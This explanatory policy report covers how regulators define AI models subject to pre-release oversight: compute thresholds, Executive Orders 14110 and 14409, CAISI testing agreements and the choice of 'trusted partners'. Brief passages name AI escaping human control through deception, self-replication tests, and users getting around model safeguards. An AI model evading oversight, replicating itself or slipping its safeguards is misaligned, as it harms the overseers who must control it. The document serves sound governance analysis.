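# How regulators define covered AI models and choose trusted partners for pre-release oversight

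## Ways of defining a covered model, and the legal terms involved

In pre-release oversight of AI, a government, or testers it accepts, examines a model before its developer offers it to the public. Any such scheme must define its covered models, meaning those the rule applies to. Some schemes also give a few outside organisations early access to a model, and someone must choose these trusted partners. The European Union published a numerical threshold in its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 left the threshold to a classified process and did not define "trusted partner".

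A good definition is hard to write because models change faster than rules. The EU's threshold dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months, and that the European Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. Abilities also spread quickly from the leading companies to everyone else. An October 2026 report in *Data Insights*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of models and chips, found that the best open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) had matched the cyber capabilities of the best closed models from six to seven months before. A regulator who needs a year to amend a definition can miss the whole period in which only a handful of companies have an ability.

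### Four tests

Governments have four basic ways of deciding whether a model counts, and they can combine them.

| Test | What it measures | Who can apply it | When the answer is available | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Arithmetic operations used in training | The developer; outsiders only roughly | Before training starts, as an estimate | Some techniques add ability without adding training operations; a fixed line covers more models every year |
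| Capability threshold | Performance on chosen tests | Anyone with the model and a good test | Late in training, or after it | Developers can avoid testing; the best models outgrow the tests |
| Size of the developer | Spending or revenue | Anyone who can see the accounts | Before any particular model exists | Small firms can build dangerous models; large ones can split up |
| Naming case by case | Whatever the official considers relevant | An official with legal power to decide | At any time, even after release | Every new version may need a new decision; companies get little warning |

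A capability threshold comes closest to what governments care about, which is whether a model can break into networks or help someone make a pathogen. Its main problem is timing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that dangerous abilities are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to establish. They add that a rule applying only once a developer has found such an ability rewards the developer for not looking. A government can avoid this second problem by running its own tests, but it needs access to the model to do so. It therefore still needs another rule, or a voluntary agreement, to determine which developers provide access.

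A capability threshold also needs tests that can still distinguish between models as they improve. One proposal in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, merges scores on several standard exams into one figure, including GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions) and HumanEval (programming problems). The scores are weighted using a statistical method that looks for the common factor behind them. But Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 92% on HumanEval in the comparison that Meta printed in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which leaves little room to rank newer models. Such exams also measure danger only indirectly, and benchmarks for safety itself are still in development, according to Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. He would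 reserve the costly safety tests for models that are above a capability threshold or meant for high-risk uses. The same model also scores higher with tools and more time to think, so whoever writes the threshold has to specify both.

A law can define coverage by the developer's size, which avoids having to measure models. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour this approach because companies at the frontier change more slowly than their products. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball later joined the White House science office. A drafter would have to count affiliates together, or a company could avoid coverage by splitting its research among several smaller ones. The wording also leaves out a small firm with one dangerous model.

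*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the training of ESM3, a protein model from the start-up EvolutionaryScale, at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. It argues that the Commission could still designate the model individually because of what it can do. Individual designation lets an official respond to developments that nobody anticipated when setting a threshold. However, a company cannot tell in advance whether its next model will be covered unless the law lists the criteria and the official follows them.

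### Counting operations: a worked example

The computing threshold is the only one of these tests that comes down to a formula. A language model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction. It takes part in about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the error. This gives the usual estimate:

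training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of July 2024: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. So

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

which is also the figure Meta itself reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The model passes a 10^25 threshold almost four times over. It misses a 10^26 threshold, the level in the since-revoked US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, by a wide margin. Meta would have had to train the same network on about 41 trillion tokens to reach it.

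The formula suits dense models such as Llama 3.1, which use every parameter for every token. Many other models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network at a time, so only their active parameters are counted. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also allow developers to estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed actually achieved. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% with either method. An error that large would not move Llama 3.1 405B across the threshold, but it can change whether a model close to the threshold is covered.

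Developers can easily calculate how much computation they used to train a model, but outsiders often cannot, because many companies no longer publish the inputs. Where figures are missing, Epoch AI estimates training computation from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold of 10^25, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. In a survey that runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI marked many of its entries as speculative and listed 22 more models that it thought fell below 10^25 but could not rule out.

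Regulators must also decide which computing operations count towards a model's training total. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include operations used to generate artificial training data, a training run that crashed and restarted, or an experimental technique that achieved nothing. They also ask whether all later use of a model counts as training if the model goes on learning after release. The Commission has answered several of these questions for the EU. It counts the operations that generate artificial data, including data the developer later discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments in generating data, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the developer distils a smaller one. Other governments could reasonably answer differently, which would give the same model different official training totals.

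### How well computation tracks capability

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, gives the fullest defence of counting training operations. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and the relationship is regular enough that researchers speak of scaling laws. A developer can estimate the figure before training and knows it before release. Third parties such as cloud companies may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. Because computation costs money, the burden falls on companies that can afford it. Erben and colleagues think every alternative measure does worse by these criteria. Epoch AI also calls training computation a useful proxy, citing its link with benchmark performance.

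The same study concedes that the link has weakened, and work from 2025 and 2026 explains why.

The largest change is reasoning at run time. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and gives better answers when it has more computing power to do so. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though Epoch AI thinks its training probably fell below even 10^25 operations. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability which would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the ratio surely varies by task. But if they are even roughly right, a developer could move a model from well above the EU line to well below it without losing ability, though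 its answers would cost more to produce. Software that lets a model use tools and remember earlier steps also raises its ability without adding to the count of training operations.

Could a regulator simply count run-time computation too? *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes something of the kind, a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two quantities:

score = a × log(training operations) + b × log(run-time operations)

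The paper itself calls this imperfect. Pre-release oversight adds another problem, because users choose the run-time figure after release, question by question. Running an AI agent also takes less computing over time. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A regulator could set a standard thinking budget for the calculation, but would need to revise it often. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers whether the AI Act's existing phrase about cumulative training computation could cover reasoning models, and finds that this would stretch the words quite far.

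Developers have also shifted effort from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, to post-training, which sharpens its reasoning and behaviour. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop in compute between those two OpenAI models to this shift. A rule that ranked them by the compute used in their final training runs would have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, although GPT-5 probably used more compute if experiments are counted too.

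Distillation also weakens the link between computation and ability. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the computation. Under the Commission's counting rule, the computation used to produce that output counts toward the small model's total, but the far larger amount used to train the large model does not.

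Better training methods also reach the same ability with fewer operations each year. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), treats this as the most widely discussed threat to rules that rely on computation. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who in 2024 called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A model trained with just under 10^25 operations today can do more than one trained with the same number in 2023, but the law treats them alike.

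All of this lets capable models fall below the compute threshold, while the number above it keeps growing because companies spend more on training every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) extrapolated from Epoch AI's database and forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Their median forecasts are probably low, since the database leaves out obscure models. They also found that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This fits the advice of Erben and colleagues, who recommend using training compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability.

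A threshold that moves with the largest training runs has its own drawbacks. A developer would need to know the size of its rivals' largest runs, which they often keep secret. And a model considered dangerous enough to examine last year would no longer be covered this year only because someone had trained a bigger one.

Few of these critics want to abandon the count. Ansari would keep it as a first screen, and Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) insist in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that a threshold is not an end in itself and needs a mechanism for updating it. Both points seem right, especially that the count should be only a first screen. A very high count is a good reason to look at a model, but a low count is no longer fair evidence that a model is harmless.

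### The legal terms

A government needs legal authority to impose whichever test it chooses. In the United States, the quickest instrument is the executive order, a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. An order can direct agencies to test models, draw up standards, seek voluntary agreements with companies, or use powers that Congress has already given them. An order alone cannot require a private company to hand over a model, because the president also needs authority from a statute or, rarely, directly from the Constitution. The Supreme Court set this limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

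Delegation occurs when a legislature gives decision-making power to the executive. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law but may not transfer its power to make laws.

Courts use the "intelligible principle" test from *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), under which a grant of authority is valid if Congress has given the official an intelligible principle to follow. The test is lenient. The Supreme Court struck down statutes for lack of such guidance in 1935, but it again upheld a broad grant in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

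The major questions doctrine is a rule for interpreting statutes. It requires an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. A plausible reading of a general phrase is not enough. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect the doctrine to require new legislation before any agency could run a licensing system for AI models.

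Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires, or if it gives enforcers so little guidance that they can apply it as they please. Courts apply this test most strictly to laws that impose criminal penalties or restrict speech, and less strictly to business regulations.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review their actions. Agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and take public comments. A court can set aside a decision that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers or skips a required step. The Act applies to agencies carrying out the president's decisions, but not to the decisions themselves. Mark and Scher worry that its procedures are too slow for AI.

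A company must normally show final agency action before a court will hear its claim under the APA. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that an action is final only if the agency has finished its decision-making and the decision determines rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. Preliminary steps and informal advice often fail one of these conditions.

Classified evidence is information that the government keeps secret on national-security grounds. When an official decision rests on it, a judge can sometimes read it without the company or its lawyers present, and the company may see only an unclassified summary or nothing. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps the information out of the case entirely if the judge accepts the claim.

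## Executive Order 14110: a published computing threshold

The Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in force from October 30, 2023 to January 20, 2025, used a published computing threshold to determine which AI developers had to report to the government. The order also included a verbal definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which described the danger that worried officials but did not determine who had to report. "Dual-use" means suited to both beneficial and harmful purposes.

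### The definition in words

| Element of the definition | How one would check it |
|---|---|
| Trained on broad data | The developer knows what data it used, but the order sets no scale for "broad" |
| Generally uses self-supervision, meaning that it learns by predicting parts of its own training data without human labels | From the training method |
| Has at least tens of billions of parameters | By counting, though the exact floor is unclear |
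| Applies across a wide range of contexts | Obvious for a chatbot, arguable for a specialised scientific model |
| Performs at a high level on dangerous tasks | By testing, once somebody has chosen the tasks and the pass mark |
| Or "could be easily modified" to do so | Judgement |
| The tasks pose a "serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety | Judgement |

The order gives three examples of dangerous tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception. It introduces them with "such as", so officials could have added others.

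"Could be easily modified" is probably the hardest phrase to apply. Anyone who has a model's files can retrain it, often for a small fraction of the original cost, or connect it to tools that its developer never tried. The order does not specify how much money or skill an easy modification may take. Read broadly, the phrase would cover almost any large open-weight model. The order also does not specify a probability, scale of harm or baseline for "serious risk". The baseline matters because whether a model substantially lowers the barrier to making a pathogen depends on what a novice could already do with a search engine and a textbook.

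If the duty to report had depended on these phrases alone, a company could have reasonably argued that the duty was too vague, especially before training, when there was no model to test.

The definition explicitly covers a model even if its developer releases it with safeguards that block dangerous uses. This makes sense because users find ways around such safeguards, and a thief who copies the model's files can remove them.

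### Interim numbers, to be updated later

Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to set the "technical conditions" for reporting and to update them regularly, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, with more than 10^23 operations;
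- any computing cluster in a single data centre whose machines were linked at over 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

A cluster at the order's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the 10^26 threshold for general models in a million seconds, or about twelve days, if it ran at its theoretical peak. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that peak, so training would take about a month. The government would therefore have known of every US site where a company could train a covered model that quickly.

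The biological threshold fits the definition less well. A model that only works with proteins is not obviously applicable "across a wide range of contexts", but the interim rule covered "any model" above the threshold. ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations, would have been at ten times the biological threshold but far below the general one.

Biden used the 10^26 figure again in a part of the order about foreign customers of US cloud companies. He directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring these companies to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. Until Commerce wrote its own test for that potential, a model counted as having it if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size described above. This part relied on the president's emergency economic powers, whereas domestic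 reporting had a different legal basis.

Commerce could update these figures without a new order from the president, but it never changed the figure for models. Its September 2024 draft of a permanent rule kept 10^26, which Commerce said was still higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The threshold was aimed at the next generation of models, and Biden's order ended too soon to tell how well it would have worked on them.

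### What companies had to report

The reporting duty applied to companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown an intent to develop one, so it could begin before training did. A company had to report its training plans, how it protected the training process from attack, who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how it protected those weights from theft.

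Third, companies had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities, and any measures taken in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

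No company had to hand over a model, wait for approval or delay a release. The interim wording also did not require companies to run tests. It covered only tests "that the company has conducted", so a company that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon had no result to report. Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about rewarding developers for not checking applies here too, although the computing threshold meant that such a company still had to report its training run.

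### The Defense Production Act argument

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for the power to compel any of this. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War so that the president could make sure industry was able to supply what national defence required. Section 705 lets the president, "in his discretion", require any person to provide reports that are necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This power expressly covers gathering information for studies of what American industry can do to support national defence. A 2012 order had already delegated it to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that also runs export controls.

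Critics objected that Biden was stretching a statute about industrial supply. The government uses a survey of jet engine makers to learn what it can buy, whereas a report on whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a virus concerns a danger to the public from a product the government may never buy. Standing quarterly reports from one industry also look more like regulation than a study. A company suing over the reports could have invoked the major questions doctrine.

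In the proposed rule it published in the Federal Register (2024), the Bureau argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need the most advanced models to remain competitive with other countries. It said the government therefore needed to know how many US companies can build such models, in case it has to stimulate production. The government also needed to know how companies test the models, because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people, and how companies secure them, because an enemy could disable or manipulate a model that the military depends on. Finally, the Bureau argued that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the models, so the government needed to know about the models' dangerous abilities to judge whether to invest in defences.

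Most of this reply is sound. The statute's wording is so broad that a judge would have struggled to find a reason in it why Commerce could not ask a possible defence supplier about reliability and security. The argument about terrorists is weaker because it treats a question of public safety as one of industrial investment, and the same reasoning could cover almost any dangerous product. The Act's survey provision would also have been a poor basis for a licensing system, because it lets the government demand reports but not forbid a release. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the argument.

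### The proposed reporting rule and the revocation

On January 26, 2024, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. It released a draft of a permanent reporting system on September 9, 2024, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024).

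Under the draft, any US person, including a company, would have had to notify the Bureau of a training run above 10^26 operations, whatever the model could do. The definition in words no longer helped determine who had to file. Each quarter the developer would email a notice of covered activities, including those planned for the next six months. The Bureau would reply with questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The questions had to address the subjects in Biden's order but "may not be limited to" them, so officials could ask about other subjects too. A developer with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The Bureau promised to keep the answers confidential.

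The draft also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the standard formula for training computation does. It treated later fine-tuning as part of training, along with the first long stage. For clusters, the Bureau raised the required link speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. Models trained on biological sequences would get a separate survey.

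The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, which is a light burden for companies of this size. Omaar (2024) criticised the reliance on computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

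The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, and the Bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day, through Executive Order 14148. The revocation removed the instruction behind the draft rule but did not change the Defense Production Act, since a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order.

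### Testing agreements with named companies

The Commerce Department had meanwhile arranged another way to access unreleased models, and this one survived the change of president. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit inside NIST, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* presents them as a framework for research, testing and evaluation. The institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

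The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to match its new instructions and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards so testers could see what the underlying model could do. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities. This is much deeper access than Biden's reporting rule would have given officials, since quarterly reports contain only what the company found.

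Tom's Hardware wrote in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major US frontier lab was now taking part. But Meta had still not signed in late June, when the White House was publicly pressing it to join, according to Hale (2026) in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

The public knows little about the agreements' terms. NIST described the agreements in press releases but did not publish their text. The May 2026 announcement includes no minimum testing period and no explanation of what happens if testers find something alarming. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the Commerce Department had removed the details from its website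 within a week of the May announcement and did not immediately explain why.

The institute later stopped publishing its research as well, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November 2026, describes a unit with no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials have been reporting informally to the White House. Some observers think this could bring it influence and money. Others fear that politics will shape its findings, which outsiders can hardly check while the reports stay secret. No statute protects the institute, so the administration can reorganize it.

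The agreements never needed a legal definition of a covered model, because each one names a company. A company that has signed knows it is included, without anyone having to count operations or argue about "serious risk". The two sides still have to agree on which models to test, but "major new models" is probably clear enough for partners who talk regularly and can each withdraw. However, a developer is not covered until it chooses to sign, no matter how capable its models are. In Executive Order 14409, Trump returned to defining a category of models, but with a secret test instead of a published number.

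## Executive Order 14409: a classified threshold set by the NSA

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Most of the order concerns the government's defences. Trump set deadlines for agencies to harden their networks and hire security specialists, and told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for companies and agencies to coordinate the search for software flaws. The rules on unreleased models are in section 3, which is about 300 words long (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

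### Who designs the test and who decides

Trump gave three officials 60 days, until August 1, to design a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers whose models might pass it. The three were the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary of War was to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. The Secretary of Homeland Security was to act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

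| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the test and the voluntary framework | The Treasury, the NSA director and the CISA director | The White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST |
| Make "such a determination" | The NSA director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and others from the War Department |

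The order gives the Treasury and Commerce a role in the first task but states none for them in the second. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS, objects that the chief of staff's role puts political judgement ahead of technical expertise. The order's wording weakens this objection slightly, because the chief of staff acts through the National Cyber Director, whose job is cybersecurity policy.

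The official name for the test is a "classified benchmarking process". Benchmarking means setting many models the same tasks and comparing their scores. In a hacking benchmark, a tester might give each model a program with a hidden flaw and record whether it finds the flaw, writes a working attack and uses it to enter a network. The order doesn't include this kind of detail or specify how much time, computing power or human help a model may have during the test.

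The order also leaves unclear what the NSA director decides. It tells the agencies to "determine the threshold" for designating a model, and its next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director. The threshold is the only thing to be determined up to that point, so on a strict reading the director sets it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reads it that way. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says the NSA decides which models meet the threshold. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, say the agencies set the threshold together and the director then applies it to each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the director both sets the threshold and applies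 it.

The difference matters most when officials disagree. If the director only sets the threshold, the order names nobody to decide whether a particular model has reached it, and a developer who wants to know must ask "the Federal Government". If the director only designates models, the Treasury and CISA have an equal say over the threshold, and either could hold out for a different one. The first reading fits the grammar better, but an agency that holds a secret test will probably end up doing both jobs. The same sentence was in the draft that Trump declined to sign in May, and the drafters did not fix it in the twelve days that followed.

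A developer has no right to see its own model's result, because agencies share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the test as one "against which industry may assess their models". This suggests that companies could run the test themselves, though they would need staff with security clearances to do so. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise developers to start obtaining clearances.

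Breaking Defense (2026) points out that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, even though the rest of the system is mostly voluntary. This is true in that the agencies must build the test whether or not anyone volunteers. But the NSA needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before customers can use it.

### The undefined terms

| Term | What the text offers | What it leaves open |
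|---|---|---|
| Covered frontier model | A model above the classified threshold | The threshold, and whether attached tools and later versions count |
| Advanced cyber capabilities | Nothing | Whether finding flaws is enough, or the model must also exploit them |
| Trusted partners | The purpose of their access: "secure innovation" and safer critical infrastructure | Who is eligible, and whether foreign organisations are |
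| "Other" trusted partners | The government gets the model before they do | Whether the government is itself a partner, and whether a developer's contractors and outside testers are |
| Choice of partners | Developers "collaborate" with the government | Criteria, deadlines, and who prevails in a disagreement |

Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, help local authorities and organisations such as rural hospitals use covered frontier models "where appropriate". The threshold for covered models was not due for 60 days, so CISA had to plan access to them when there might not yet be any.

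It is unclear what should count as a "model." In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Nguyen argues that a model that seems unremarkable when tested alone can become a potent hacking tool once somebody connects it to other software and live networks. He proposes that the government designate whole systems, including the software around the model. This would reflect the danger better, but a developer can't know before release what its customers will build, so officials would have to choose a standard set of tools for the test.

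The order also has a gap for models that a company never releases. O'Brien wants the NSA to test those too, since companies use their strongest models internally first and may keep some of them there. The order covers models "under development", so a company could ask for such a model to be assessed. But the period of government access runs up to a planned release to partners. If the company plans no release, the order doesn't specify when the government should get the model.

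Lawyers had to advise clients on coverage without knowing the threshold. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) suggests using the threshold of 10^26 operations in several state laws as a reference point, and says the federal category is likely to be no broader in substance than the states'. That is a reasonable guess for large general models, but less reliable for a smaller model trained specially for hacking.

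### No statute, no licence and no enforceable rights

Trump named no statute for section 3 and cited only his authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", whereas Biden had cited the Defense Production Act for the reporting duty he imposed. Section 3 did not need a statute because it gives orders only to officials.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that Trump had no power to create such a requirement without a statute.

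The disclaimer in section 3(c) applies only to section 3, and it withholds authority for a licensing system without forbidding one. Section 5(a) preserves every power that other laws give to agencies, so the disclaimer does not guarantee that the government will leave developers' releases alone. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against two Anthropic models.

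Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, prevents the order from creating any right that a court could enforce against the government. A developer whose trade secrets were leaked by an official, or a hospital that the agencies refused to accept as a partner, would have to sue under some other law. A designation by itself would also be hard to challenge. It imposes no duty on the developer, so it probably fails the requirement in *Bennett v. Spear* that a final action have legal consequences. A vagueness claim would fail too, because the order has no penalty that an unclear definition could trigger.

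WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that the government cannot veto a launch and that developers still control its date. This is legally correct, but the order does not specify what happens to a company that stays out, and Arnold & Porter think this leaves agencies room to develop incentives. Levi and colleagues warn that such a company might be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts or a place among the trusted partners. Those incentives could be considerable because many AI developers are also government contractors.

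### Where "trusted partners" came from

Companies began limiting access to models with strong hacking skills before the government had a policy on them. In early April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it generally, so that defenders could find and fix flaws before other people had models that could exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names the launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

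On the day Trump signed the order, Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reported that Project Glasswing was growing from around 50 organisations to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives some idea of how the company chose the new partners. They came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic had consulted the US government and others about the expansion.

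OpenAI had a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. On May 7, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a specialised model. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that the model went to vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, and that those in the highest tier received a version with fewer guardrails. A source told Axios that the model's abilities roughly matched those of Mythos.

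CSIS traces the order to these releases and to the competition for access that followed between federal agencies and private companies. This history helps explain the phrase "trusted partners". To Anthropic or OpenAI, a trusted partner was a customer that the company had vetted and was willing to supply. The company bore the risk of a bad choice and did not have to explain its reasons.

Trump's order brought the government into that choice without adopting either company's criteria. The change has some merit, because officials know about threats that a company does not, and a software company is an odd body to decide which country's water utilities get protection first. deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, see a benefit for developers too, who would no longer have to invent a process as Anthropic did. But an official's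 choice of partner raises questions of fairness that a private company's choice of customer usually does not, and the order does not address them.

### From the May draft to the signed order

The White House cancelled a signing ceremony planned for May 21 about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). David Sacks, who had left as the White House's AI adviser in March, had called the president that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's fears that a voluntary review would turn into licensing and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

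PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) lists Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the reported opponents and OpenAI as a reported supporter. Some objected to the Treasury's role, and others worried that the review could stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that do their own safety testing.

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft in full, and the final order is almost identical. The drafters cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the designers must consult. The draft had listed the director of NIST but not the Secretary. The other changes to section 3 are minor rewordings, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government", and none of them defines a term that the draft left undefined.

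The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* treats the shorter period as the most substantial change. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, reports that some in the industry had wanted 14 days, so the period was a compromise. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, calls the result a minor win for the tech industry but thinks Sacks lost the larger fight, because Trump signed practically the same document.

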